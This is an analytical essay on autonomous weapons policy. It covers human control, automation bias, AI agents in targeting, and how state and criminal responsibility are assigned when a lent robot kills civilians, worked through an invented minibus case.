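Deveraux thinks the directive explains how to develop and test an autonomous weapon but gives commanders very little help in deciding when to use one. The word "appropriate" appears in it nearly two dozen times. One of its few instructions on use is to employ the weapons with "appropriate care" and in line with the law, but he notes that this could apply to any weapon. He proposes a policy with four pillars to fill the gap.

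**Certification** requires people to qualify before they plan for or operate the weapons. An existing school, such as the Army's artillery or aviation centre, would oversee training and doctrine. Soldiers would earn a formal qualification through study and simulated missions, as the Army's joint fires observers do.

**Authority** determines who may order the weapon's use. Deveraux would vary this by weapon and theatre. A division or joint task force might control weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could authorise the use of less controversial ones. He warns against reserving every decision for the defence secretary or a regional commander, because that would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon and limit its use.

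Restrictions would come mainly from a planning checklist, on which staff would record where the weapon may operate, how long it may go without human contact, which targets it may attack in each phase, and why the situation calls for it. The Pentagon could add general bans, for example on attacking people or wheeled vehicles that look like civilian ones. Deveraux prefers few such bans because they would also rule out some sensible uses.

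**Accountability** would require units to report and investigate unintended attacks, and to share what they learn with designers and trainers. He suggests a database like the one the military keeps for aviation accidents.

The framework suits loans fairly well because its pillars are easy to divide between lender and receiver. The lender could certify the receiver's operators. The two states could agree which commander may release the weapon, and they could complete the checklist together. A shared database would also let the lender learn of errors that occurred while the receiver was using the weapon, such as mistaking a water tanker for a fuel lorry.

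Deveraux's account of human control is less convincing. He argues that people are always in control of these weapons because they design them, assign their missions and decide when and where to use them. If that were enough, no launch could count as a loss of control, and the term would not distinguish a careful launch from a reckless one. He also wants policy to declare that a lawful plan by trained and certified staff satisfies the requirement for appropriate judgement. But a plan that meets every requirement at six in the morning can be out of date by eight, when people come out to look for bread. Deveraux partly acknowledges this, since he expects the early restrictions to be tightest for armies, whose weapons are the most likely to end up in morally ambiguous situations.

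### Does someone have to approve the strike itself?

Horowitz argues that authorisation before launch is enough for human control. Since 1980 the US Navy has used Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships. When too many missiles approach for a person to handle, the operator switches it to automatic. Horowitz finds human judgement in both the commander's decision to defend the ship and the operator's decision to turn on automatic mode, even though nobody approves individual shots. He applies the same reasoning to a future air-to-air missile that finds its own target after launch and cannot be recalled. He says today's radar-guided missiles already work in much the same way, with a less capable seeker.

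Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary whom Deveraux quotes, makes a similar argument. He says a strike meets the standard if it is part of a sequence tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. He thinks requiring direct control of each step would be impractical and would overburden people in combat.

ARI takes the opposite position. It wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could obtain waivers, and defences against fast attacks, such as Phalanx, would be exempt. ARI argues that an operator with no time to think will approve whatever the machine proposes, and so is not really supervising it. The rule would also make human approval the norm and full autonomy an exception that needs justification.

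Five seconds might be enough for an operator to notice a child beside a lorry, but not to find out whether the lorry belongs to an aid agency. In that time a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres, so the scene may have changed by the time the operator answers. The rule also doesn't help when a robot's link has failed. The robot would have to hold its fire unless it had a waiver, and commanders facing heavy jamming would want waivers for most missions. The proposal would be useful mainly as a minimum, with longer times for crowded places.

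The main issue in this disagreement is how much can change between the human decision and the strike. A missile fired over open sea may take a minute to reach an area that contains only warships, so the commander's judgement will still be sound when the missile arrives. A robot that patrols a street for an hour may meet hundreds of people its commander knew nothing about. Horowitz's argument is strong for the missile and much weaker for the robot, and he seems to accept this. He calls an autonomous tank one of the hardest weapons to build and test, and expects it to have extensive human oversight and a narrower set of missions unless the technology advances substantially.

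For a lent robot, authorisation before launch would be easiest to defend if it expired quickly. A commander could approve ten minutes of operation in one street, then reassess the situation before approving ten more. This would take more of the commander's time, but it would bring the American standard closer to the UN experts' wording without requiring a person to approve every shot.

### How readily people accept a machine's advice

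An approval step protects civilians only if the operator is willing to disagree with the machine. Psychologists call the tendency to defer to machines "automation bias". Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it were more likely to miss the event than students working without it. They also tended to follow the aid's advice when it was wrong, even though reliable instruments in front of them showed the error.

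*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested a decision closer to a military one. Volunteers briefly saw aerial images, judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, which was in fact random. When it disagreed, most people changed their answer, and their accuracy fell substantially. The volunteers were unsure of what they had seen, as an operator watching shaky video would be.

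Experience with AI seems to affect how much people trust it, but not steadily. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a person or a computer. People who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

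None of these people were soldiers using a weapon they had trained on, and nobody would die if they answered wrongly. Trained crews may do better, but stress, fatigue and lack of time would probably make them do worse. The results are consistent enough that an army should not treat an "approve" button as proof of human control.

The 2024 survey points to a particular risk with loans, because a borrower's crew may learn enough in a two-week course to trust the robot but not enough to recognize when it fails. The lender could ask the operator to classify the target before seeing the machine's answer. Trainers could also plant known errors in exercises and count how many the crew catches, since 500 approvals in a row could mean either that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking it.

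### Deciding in advance, as patients do

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive" to preserve careful human reasoning when a machine acts too fast for it. A commander would decide beforehand what an autonomous system may do in situations where nobody could decide in time. Devitt models this on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide.

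Preparation matters more than the document that states what the system may do. Commanders would work with the system in training, trials and simulation until they understood how it behaves. Simulators would slow down a system that reacts in milliseconds so that people could examine each of its choices. They would speed up one that spends weeks crossing an ocean, because people stop paying attention when nothing happens. For a swarm, planners would test many risky situations and use the results to write guidance. Officers with the necessary authority would write the document only after this preparation, with advice from experts and under no time pressure.

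According to Devitt, people are morally responsible for a decision if they made it freely, had the knowledge and ability to make it, and could reasonably foresee the consequences. Preparation of this kind is meant to meet those conditions before the system acts. In a loan, if the lender's officers do this preparation and the receiver's commander only inherits the document, the person who activates the robot may not know enough to be responsible in Devitt's sense. Both sides would therefore need to take part in the preparation, and a new commander would have to go through at least some of it too.

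Devitt acknowledges that the chapter proposes only a method. It does not specify the legal requirements, prohibitions or operating limits that a particular directive would need, or assess the risks. Much of the hardest work therefore remains, because the usefulness of an advance directive depends on which situations its drafters anticipated. They might provide for soldiers who surrender by raising their hands but not for soldiers who do so by holding up a piece of cardboard, as some did in the Kharkiv region in 2025.

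The comparison with medicine is also limited because patients accept the consequences of unclear instructions about their own bodies, while a commander's instructions affect strangers who have not agreed to anything. Doctors can also ask the family what an ambiguous sentence meant, but nobody can clarify a directive for a robot without a communications link. A control directive therefore needs a cautious default that stops the robot from firing in any situation the directive does not cover. It should also expire, because a directive written for a city in March may be dangerously wrong by May.

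### When an AI agent assigns the tasks

So far a person has told the robot what to do. An AI agent can add a layer between them by turning a commander's order into tasks for several machines. The Pentagon is moving in this direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revised American targeting doctrine that officials approved in April but did not publish. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, and describes future systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines without supplying them.

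A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That may accurately describe current practice, but Directive 3000.09 does not require it. On the same day, the department announced a network of AI agents to help commanders with battle management and targeting. The department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said human judgement would stay at the centre of every targeting decision.

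In February 2026 Wired described a demonstration that illustrates what an agent might decide, run by the American company Scout AI at a military base in California. A person ordered the system to send a ground vehicle to a checkpoint and use two drones to destroy a blue truck 500 metres east of an airfield. A large language model interpreted the order and passed instructions to smaller models on the vehicle and the drones. The vehicle drove to its position and released the drones, which searched for the truck. One of them flew at it and exploded.

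The human approved the mission, the number of drones and a described target. The software planned how to carry out the order, decided which object matched the description, and chose when to detonate. The drone reportedly destroyed the truck. One success on a prepared site cannot show how often the system would pick the wrong truck, or whether a supervisor could have stopped it in time.

The test also shows how hard such a system is to classify. If there is only one blue truck east of the airfield, the person has in effect selected an individual target, and the attack looks semi-autonomous under the American definitions. If there are three, the software selects the target. The order would be worded the same way in both cases, so the commander might not know which kind of attack they had authorised.

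Experiments on AI planning have mostly measured speed. In US Air Force trials in 2025, software proposed plans for air battles within seconds, while human teams took about a quarter of an hour. A general who described the results said that not all of the software's plans were workable. People still chose between the plans, but the figures do not show how well they would have caught a bad one with only seconds to choose.

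Approving a plan is different from approving the attacks in it. Suppose a battalion commander tells an agent to secure a crossroads with six lent robots. The agent sends two to watch the side streets, has one block the road with its hull, and places the other three where they can fire on the bus station. Each task looks harmless on the commander's screen, but together they may force a crowd towards the guns. The Modern War Institute has argued that checking each action separately cannot detect harm that comes from the sequence.

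CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would be sensible for loans, because the parts may come from different owners. For example, a lender might test six robots that each obey a trained operator, and the receiver might then connect them to a software agent the lender has never seen. The lender's tests would no longer cover the system the receiver is using, even though no individual robot had changed.

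A lender could require the receiver to get its approval before connecting any software agent. It could also build its limits into the robots, so that they refuse forbidden targets whether a person or an agent gives the order. The receiver would have to decide which permitted orders need its commander's approval. The agent could choose routes and camera positions, while a person approved each target after seeing which machine would attack, what weapon it would use, and who else was nearby. The robots should also record whether each order came from a person or an agent, because orders sent by an agent through the operator's account would otherwise look the same as the operator's own.

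## Who is responsible for unlawful harm

When a lent robot kills civilians, soldiers from two states and the staff of a company may all have contributed. The law of state responsibility determines which governments must answer for the deaths, and criminal law determines whether anyone goes to prison. Neither has rules specifically for lent robots, so this section works through an invented case.

State A lends six armed robots and their crew to a coalition fighting an enemy army in a city. A major from state B commands the battalion that uses them, and a private company under contract to A maintains the software. The major orders the crew to run a robot in autonomous mode for an hour to attack armoured vehicles on a street whose residents left the day before. Some residents have since come back, and the battalion's drone overhead could show them, but nobody checks its video. The robot mistakes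 a minibus with steel sheets over its windows for an armoured carrier and kills eight people. Two days earlier the company had changed the target profile, and A's test engineers knew that the new version sometimes made this mistake but had not told B.

### Whose act was the strike?

The rules on state responsibility come mainly from the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which the UN's International Law Commission drafted. Courts treat most of the articles as customary law, although they are not a treaty. A state is responsible for conduct that is legally attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, notes that AI changes neither condition but can make attribution harder.

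Under Article 4, the acts of a state's organs, including its armed forces, are acts of the state. If A had lent the robots without a crew and B's soldiers had operated them, the strike would have been B's act, even though A owned the robots. It would still have been B's act if the major had disobeyed B's orders, because Article 7 covers officials who exceed their authority, and Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. In 1929 a claims commission held Mexico responsible for two officers who shot a French citizen after failing to extort money from him, because they had used their military status to do it.

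In the minibus case A's own crew ran the robot, and they are an organ of A. Article 6 would make their conduct B's act alone if A had placed them at B's disposal. For that, following B's orders is not enough; the crew would have to act for B's purposes and under B's exclusive direction and control. The rule fits cases such as a judge whom one state lends to another state's courts. In 1931 an arbitrator similarly held that Britain was not responsible for the carelessness of a British consul in Persia who lost some papers while temporarily running the French consulate.

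Soldiers on loan rarely meet this test. State A still has full command of its crew, can punish them, and limits when they may fire. The strike therefore probably remains A's act even though State B's major ordered it. B is responsible too, because the major is an organ of B and ordered the attack without having anyone check the drone's video. When several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, Article 47 allows an injured state to claim against each of them, but it cannot recover more than it lost.

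Responsibility is easier to assign if the crew stays under A's orders. Suppose the major could only ask for support, and a captain from A decided whether to provide it. The strike would then be A's act. B might still be responsible for its own contribution, for example if the major had told the captain the street was empty, knowing it was not.

The company's staff are private individuals, so their conduct is not normally an act of a state. Article 8 makes an exception for people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. If the crew had fallen ill and a company technician had run the robot on the major's orders, the strike would have been B's act. A careless software update by the company would not become A's act just because A had paid for it, but A would still be responsible for failing to check it.

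| Arrangement | Whose act the strike is | What the other state may still answer for |
|---|---|---|
| B's soldiers operate the robot | B's | A: assisting knowingly, or failing in its own duties before delivery |
| A's crew works under B's exclusive control | B's, under Article 6 | A: its own earlier failures |
| A's crew follows B's orders within limits set by A | Probably A's | B: the major's order and failure to check |
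| A's crew takes orders only from A | A's | B: any false information or other knowing assistance |
| A technician operates the robot on B's instructions | B's, under Article 8 | A: its own failure to test the software |

### When a mistake is not a violation

Responsibility for a strike requires both attribution and a breach of a rule. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) describes a base with an automated gun near a front line. Villagers carrying machetes for protection flee towards the base in the dark, and the gun's software identifies them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they wrongly confirm the threat, and the commander authorises fire. In the other, the gun fires without waiting for confirmation.

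Pacholska argues that an honest and reasonable mistake does not violate the principle of distinction, so the state in the first version may have broken no rule. In 2005, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission similarly declined to find a violation because the evidence did not suggest that Eritrean gunners had meant to hit Ethiopian civilians. The United States and Israel also interpret the rule as requiring intent. Gaeta (2024) disagrees, arguing in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that a state breaches the ban on attacking civilians even if its mistake was reasonable.

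The disagreement does not affect the minibus case, because nobody took the simple precaution of checking the drone's video. But suppose the crew had checked it, seen an empty street, and activated the robot a minute before the minibus turned the corner. On Pacholska's view, B might owe the families nothing if its forces had taken every feasible precaution, and the same would be true if a human gunner had made the mistake.

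### When lending counts as assistance

Even if the strike is B's act alone, A may be responsible under Article 16 for helping. Zigane sets out three conditions. A must know the circumstances that make B's conduct unlawful; A must give the help in order to facilitate that conduct, and the help must actually facilitate it; and the conduct must be unlawful for A as well. The purpose requirement comes from the commission's commentary, not the article itself, and lawyers disagree about how strictly to apply it.

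A's engineers knew that the robot sometimes confused minibuses with armoured carriers. They did not know that B would use it on a street with civilians, so the eight deaths alone probably would not make A responsible for assistance. The case against A would be much stronger if A kept supplying updates after B killed people in two more minibuses. Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* gives a similar example, in which one state sends another a list of possible targets, which the other attacks without proper human approval. In that example, the supplying state becomes responsible once it learns of this, for instance because the same mistakes keep happening.

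Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions may require more of A, because it obliges states to "ensure respect" for the conventions. Boutin reads this as covering violations that a state should have known about. The United States, among others, does not accept that the article creates such broad duties regarding other countries' forces.

Zigane argues that American military aid to Israel during the war in Gaza meets all three conditions of Article 16, partly because UN reports had already documented Israeli violations. Those reports are good evidence that the US government knew of the allegations. The argument is weaker on whether the US intended to assist violations, because aid meant to help an ally's military operations is not necessarily meant to help it break the law. A court that required proof of a specific wish to assist violations would find very few arms suppliers responsible.

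A state must also be willing to bring a claim. Zigane points out that the basic rules of humanitarian law are owed to all states, so any state may invoke a violation, not only the one whose citizens died. Other states may also respond with lawful measures such as suspending arms exports, but in practice alliances and trade make them reluctant. The families of the eight people usually depend on a government to take up their case, and the International Court of Justice can hear it only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction.

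### Forces under a shared command

If the coalition belongs to an international organisation, A and B may both argue that the strike was the organisation's act. Under Article 7 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011), an organisation is responsible for the conduct of forces that a state lends to it if it has "effective control" over that conduct. Courts have disagreed about what "effective control" means.

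The European Court of Human Rights' *Behrami and Behrami v. France and Saramati v. France, Germany and Norway* (2007) concerned KFOR, the NATO-led force in Kosovo. In March 2000, boys found unexploded cluster bomblets in an area where French troops led the force. One boy died and his brother lost his sight. Their family said France had failed to mark or clear the site. The other applicant, Saramati, complained that KFOR had detained him unlawfully. National commanders led KFOR's brigades under their own countries' rules of engagement, while KFOR's headquarters had operational control.

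The court asked whether the UN Security Council, which had authorised the mission, kept "ultimate authority and control". It decided that the Council did, and so attributed the conduct to the UN. Because the court has no jurisdiction over the UN, it dismissed both complaints. The law commission later observed that operational control seems more relevant than ultimate control, because ultimate control hardly implies any part in the act itself. That criticism is persuasive, since the Security Council had no say in whether French soldiers put up warning signs. The decision still has influence, however. According to *What's Wrong with Behrami and Saramati?*, a British court followed its approach nearly ten years later in *Kontic*.

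Dutch judges reached a different result in the Nuhanović case. Hasan Nuhanović was an interpreter for the UN in Srebrenica, Bosnia. After the town fell in July 1995, Dutch peacekeepers made his family leave their compound, and Bosnian Serb forces killed his father and brother. In 2013 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands held the Dutch state responsible. The court found that although the soldiers were part of a UN force, the Dutch government had taken part in decisions about the evacuation and had effective control over their actions. It also accepted that the same conduct could be attributed to both the UN and the Netherlands.

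If the coalition in the minibus example had a UN mandate, A and B could cite Behrami and refer the families to the UN, but national courts generally cannot hear claims against the UN. A court following Nuhanović would instead look at who controlled the particular strike. A phone call in which A's defence ministry approved the autonomous mode would be strong evidence against A.

Keeping a stop command might also make A more likely to be held responsible. In an earlier stage of the Nuhanović case, an appeal court said that the power to prevent the conduct was relevant to effective control. A lender that watches the video and can halt the robot from its own capital, but does nothing, may therefore find it hard to blame the coalition. That could discourage states from keeping a stop command, although giving it up would be a poor way to avoid responsibility.

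### If the borrower is an armed group

Suppose A had given the robots to an armed group instead of to B's army. The group is not an organ of A, so the strike would be A's act only under Article 8 or if the group depended on A so completely that it was in effect part of the state. The leading case is Nicaragua v. United States, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The United States had armed, trained and financed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that this support was not enough to make the contras' violations American acts, and that the United States would have needed effective control of the operations in which they occurred.

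The criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in the Tadić case in 1999. A state needed only "overall control" of an organised group, which included helping to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions. Zigane thinks this test suits AI better, because it is very difficult to prove that a state directed a particular violation when software obscures who decided what. But the International Court of Justice rejected the Tadić test for state responsibility in 2007, so a claimant in that court would still have to show control of the operation itself.

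An autonomous weapon might make this easier to prove in some cases. If A set the target profile, the street and the hour, and the group only unloaded the robot and switched it on, A would come close to directing the attack. If A supplied a general profile for armoured vehicles and the group chose the street, the Nicaragua judgment suggests that the strike would not be A's act. The same distinction would matter for foreign drone crews in Sudan, where there is little evidence of who chose the targets.

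A could still be responsible for its own acts. In Nicaragua the court found that the United States had encouraged violations by producing a manual on guerrilla warfare and giving it to the contras, even though it was not responsible for the violations themselves. A court might make a similar finding if A supplied a target profile that included ambulances or trained a group to ignore surrender.

### Can the robot itself be an organ of the state?

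Boutin argues that a state is responsible for a violation only if human conduct helped to cause it, and that the relevant person changes as machines become more autonomous. If an operator actually controls the weapon, the operator's conduct counts. When an air defence system fires automatically, the relevant decisions are to activate it and set its limits. If an operator formally approves recommendations but has no time to judge them, the relevant conduct may be the decision to adopt the system. Boutin finds the link to human conduct too weak to establish state responsibility only for a possible future machine that could develop beyond human control.

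On this account the minibus strike raises no special difficulty, because the major and the crew decided to activate the robot. Gaeta reaches the same result more directly. The law commission deliberately left causation out of its rules on attribution, which depend on whether somebody was acting for the state. If soldiers launch an attack for their state, the attack is the state's act even if the weapon then behaves unexpectedly. Gaeta adds that if deciding to deploy an automatic gun is a close enough link, deciding to deploy a more advanced machine should be too.

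Gaeta has the better argument. A rule requiring investigators to trace the strike through the robot's software would reward states for using software nobody can explain. It would also treat robots differently from ordinary missiles, since a state is still responsible for a missile strike when the guidance fails.

Pacholska agrees that the commander's decision is enough today, but is concerned about fairness to the commander in future. If a fully autonomous weapon that could change its own rules of operation malfunctioned after passing its legal review and working well in similar conditions, a state's responsibility might depend on finding that the commander did something wrong. Pacholska therefore proposes treating such a weapon as a state "agent", which would have much the same legal effect as treating it as an organ of the state. In 1949 the International Court of Justice defined a UN agent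 broadly, as any person through whom the organisation acts, and Pacholska would extend the idea to objects. The machine would have no legal personality or moral responsibility. Pacholska presents this as a possible change to the law.

Rohit Gupta objects in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024) that the commission's references to organs, entities and groups all mean human beings, and that nobody has identified a legal basis for including machines. He suggests relying on a state's duty to prevent harm from its territory, though he concedes a state could defend itself by showing it had made reasonable efforts.

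Loans create a further problem for Pacholska's proposal, which would attribute the machine's conduct to the state that fields it. In the minibus case, A owns the robot and programmed it, but B's major sent it into the street. Lawyers would have to argue about whose agent the robot was, and whether A had placed it at B's exclusive disposal while still supplying its software. The existing rules avoid this dispute because they depend only on what people did.

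A treaty could deal with the fairness problem more simply by making states pay for certain kinds of harm without proof of a violation. States already accept this for satellites that crash to Earth, and states that launch a satellite together are each liable for the full damage. Boutin suggests that governments discuss strict liability for military AI, which would need new rules. For a lent robot, the satellite model would let the families claim from either A or B, and the two governments would then divide the cost between them.

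### Duties that begin before the strike

Boutin also argues that a state can be responsible long before its weapon hurts anyone, because developing or buying the weapon is itself state conduct. A state may be in breach if it fails to check whether the system can comply with humanitarian law, or continues a project after learning that it cannot. A responsible state must stop the breach, give assurances where appropriate that it will not happen again, and pay any compensation owed.

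For a loan, this account usefully separates A's failure from B's. A knew of a fault that mattered for civilian safety but delivered the update without a warning. B accepted the update without asking what had changed. Boutin argues that a state acquiring technology must actively seek such information, and that secrecy and deliberate ignorance are no excuse. Both states would still have failed, whichever state the law held responsible for the strike.

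### Could the operator or the major go to prison?

State responsibility does not usually require proof of intent, but most war crimes do. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Gaeta argues that whoever launches an autonomous weapon performs the physical part of this crime, even if a fault makes the weapon strike the wrong people. It is harder to determine whether the user had the required state of mind.

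The ICC can convict someone of attacking civilians only if they knew that the people under attack were civilians. Neither the crew nor the major knew that the robot would attack the minibus, so a conviction seems unlikely. The ICC can also prosecute disproportionate attacks in wars between states, but only if the accused knew that the harm to civilians would be clearly excessive.

The Yugoslavia tribunal was stricter with commanders. In the Galić case, about the siege of Sarajevo, it held that recklessness about whether the victims were civilians could be enough. Under that approach, prosecutors could argue that the major knew families often returned in the mornings and chose not to look. Choosing to ignore a serious risk would normally be reckless, but forgetting to check would not.

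Knowledge of earlier errors would strengthen a prosecution. Gaeta suggests that someone who keeps using a weapon after it has attacked the wrong targets might intend the next such attack in the legal sense. That is plausible if the robot attacks almost every minibus it encounters. But if it makes the mistake once in a thousand times, the ICC would probably not find that the user knew the deaths would happen.

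Ordinary criminal law often covers carelessness. Gaeta describes an American driver who was convicted after his Tesla, while steering itself, crashed and killed two people in 2019. He still had a duty to supervise the car. B's military law may likewise punish the major for neglecting a duty, even if the war crime charge fails. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 personnel but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that they had not meant to attack a hospital.

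### When a commander answers for subordinates

Article 28 of the Rome Statute can make commanders criminally responsible for crimes they did not order. It applies when forces under a commander's effective control commit a crime because the commander failed to control them properly. The commander must have known about the crime or, in the circumstances, should have known, and must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it, or to report it to the authorities.

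Article 28's "should have known" standard is lower than intent, but the article applies to the major only if a subordinate committed a crime. The robot cannot commit one, and the crew probably did not either, because they lacked intent. If a crew member had seen the families on the video and let the robot continue, that person might be guilty of a war crime. The major might then be guilty too if the major had ignored warnings that the crew was doing this.

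B's major could be held responsible for the crew's crimes even though the crew is foreign, because the major could give them orders and stop the mission. But only A could punish them, so the major would have to report a suspected crime to A's authorities and stop using the crew in the meantime. The ICC dealt with a similar problem in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese leader whose fighters went to help the president of the Central African Republic in 2002. Trial judges convicted him in 2016 over their crimes. The appeal judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered the difficulties he faced in commanding troops remotely in another country. An officer in A's capital might make the same argument.

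States also differ over how far up the chain of command criminal responsibility should reach. Australia's Brereton Report found credible information that Australian soldiers had committed war crimes in Afghanistan, but said that nobody above patrol commander should bear criminal responsibility. O'Sullivan (2024), in *Command Responsibility in the Brereton Report*, argues that this approach might comply with international law, because the law contains such a wide range of standards, but that the approach does not strike the best balance between fairness and deterrence. Gray (2022), in *The Doctrine of Command Responsibility in Australian Military Law*, describes the doctrine's legal basis as controversial and uncertain. A and B should therefore not assume that their prosecutors would treat the same major alike.

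### Relying on an ally's recommendation

Suppose instead that A's software had only identified the minibus as a command vehicle, and B's major had to approve the strike. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes an officer in this position in 2026. An ally's AI recommends a target with a confidence score of 0.94. The officer did not build or review the software and has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 seconds for legal advice. The officer asks the lawyer whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own.

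The article found no published Australian doctrine that settled how an officer should treat such a recommendation, but the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions still apply. An officer may rely on an ally's information if that is reasonable, as officers have long done with foreign intelligence reports. A confidence score of 0.94 is not enough by itself to make reliance reasonable. The officer also needs to know what the score measures and whether the software has worked on similar vehicles in similar streets.

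If the major had no way to discover the fault, a war crime conviction would be unlikely and unfair. An essay in Inside Story raises the question of whether responsibility then moves up to whoever put the soldier in that position. That may happen under the rules of state responsibility and military discipline, but it is harder in criminal law, because the senior officer who bought the system may have known nothing about the minibus.

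The Cove proposes a second approval for riskier strikes and a set of questions for the legal adviser. One question is whether any evidence for the target comes from a source other than the AI. A few seconds of drone video might have provided that check for the minibus. If there is no time for an independent check and nobody is in immediate danger, the major should refuse the strike.

### Why suppliers are hard to reach

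The ICC can try only individuals, so it cannot try the company that changed the target profile. The company's engineers are hard to prosecute too. Gaeta explains that a war crime needs a link to an armed conflict, while programmers usually work in peacetime without a particular war in mind. Some lawyers argue that programmers could still be guilty if they foresaw the risk of a crime. An engineer who helps somebody else commit a crime is guilty at the ICC only if they meant their help to facilitate it.

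The minibus case weakens part of this defence, because the company updated the software during the battle. An engineer who widened the profile at the request of an officer in the city was clearly connected to the conflict. Intent would still be missing if the engineer had made a mistake. Messages showing that the officer had asked for a profile covering civilian vehicles, and that the engineer had knowingly supplied it, would be evidence of intent.

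Civil claims face other barriers. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Families sued the US government and companies that had helped to build the ship's Aegis combat system. An American appeal court dismissed the claims in 1992, because US law bars suits over the military's combat activities and the judges extended that protection to the manufacturers. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability. No court ruled on whether the system's design had contributed to the error.

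It is easier to hold the company responsible through a contract than through a criminal court. A could require the company to report known faults, preserve its test data and compensate A for careless updates. B needs the same rights against the company, or a promise that A will enforce them on B's behalf. Boutin adds that states have a duty to regulate companies within their jurisdiction, so A might be in breach if its law let the company sell targeting software without any checks.

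### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that autonomous weapons could leave nobody to blame. He started from the principle that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose wrongly, and they cannot predict everything a machine will do after it learns from experience. The commander sent it into battle but did not control its choice of target. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

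The argument builds on a dilemma that Andreas Matthias described in 2004. As Gaeta summarises it, machines that learn from their surroundings will inevitably make mistakes that their makers and users could not foresee, so society must either accept harm for which nobody is responsible or give up the machines and their benefits.

One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk without controlling how it turns out. Someone who releases a dangerous dog in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even though the dog chose which child to bite. Similarly, a commander who sends an unpredictable weapon into a crowded street can be blamed for that decision. Sparrow would answer that this is unfair to a commander whose superiors ordered the weapon's use and said it was safe. That may be right, but it suggests that the superiors are to blame, not that nobody is.

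Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller offered a different reply in 2016, comparing robots to bridges, which engineers build to a safety standard that still allows a small chance of collapse. If a robot meets a standard of reliability that is fair to the people at risk, a remaining error may be an accident for which nobody deserves blame. If it falls short, whoever approved or deployed it is responsible. This works only if somebody can measure the robot's reliability and set a standard that is fair to people like those in the minibus, who never agreed to the risk and gained nothing from it.

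State responsibility closes part of the gap, because A and B can owe compensation even if no one had criminal intent. It does not satisfy people who want a guilty person punished. Compensation may also become a routine cost of using the weapon, unless the state has to correct the fault.

A criminal case over the eight deaths would be difficult because no single person both knew enough and decided to use the robot. A's engineers knew about the fault, but B's major made the decision. The deaths do not depend on the unpredictability that concerned Sparrow. The same thing could happen with a lent missile that had a known fault, although frequent software updates make it more likely. Requiring A to tell B about known errors before the next mission would do more to close the gap between knowledge and decision than a new theory of machine agency.

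### What weapon reviews would settle

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful to use in some or all circumstances. This duty applies when a state develops, acquires or adopts a weapon. Borrowing one for combat is probably covered, so the lending state's review should not replace the borrowing state's own.

In the minibus case, A's review could establish which vehicles the robot confuses and in what conditions. B could then test it with local vehicles, including those residents covered with steel for protection. If both states signed a list of known errors, neither could later claim ignorance of them. A could describe the errors without revealing its source code.

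The update two days before the strike would need separate attention. The Cove recommends that Australia make updating, retraining or replacing an AI model a trigger for repeating its legal review. A full review of every small correction would be impractical in a war, so the two states could agree that any change to what the robot may attack needs a fresh review, but a repair to the battery display does not.

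Two careful reviews would mainly show what each state knew, or should have discovered, before the major gave the order. They would still not settle whether the major acted lawfully that morning.

### What the logs could prove

Investigators would need a record of the robot's software version, mode and sensor images, and of how it classified the minibus. They would also need to know who activated the robot, who could have stopped it, and what each person saw at the time. The Cove suggests recording the AI model, its confidence score, the checks people made and any doubts about the training data. The table applies such records to the minibus case.

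| What the records show | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A had a test report about minibuses and did not send it to B | A failed in its own duty to warn |
| B received the report but did not pass it to the major | B is responsible for a failure above the major's level |
| The major watched live video of families in the street | The major may have known that civilians were at risk |
| The crew pressed stop and the robot kept going | The crew is less to blame; engineers must look for a fault or jamming |
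| A's defence ministry approved the autonomous mode | The strike was more clearly under A's control |
| An officer asked the company to widen the profile | The officer and the engineer both need investigating |

The robot should send copies of its records to both states as soon as its link allows, because the original may be destroyed with the robot. Each state should keep a sealed copy that the company cannot alter. Otherwise the only party able to read the evidence could be the company or A, which have the strongest reason to find an innocent explanation.

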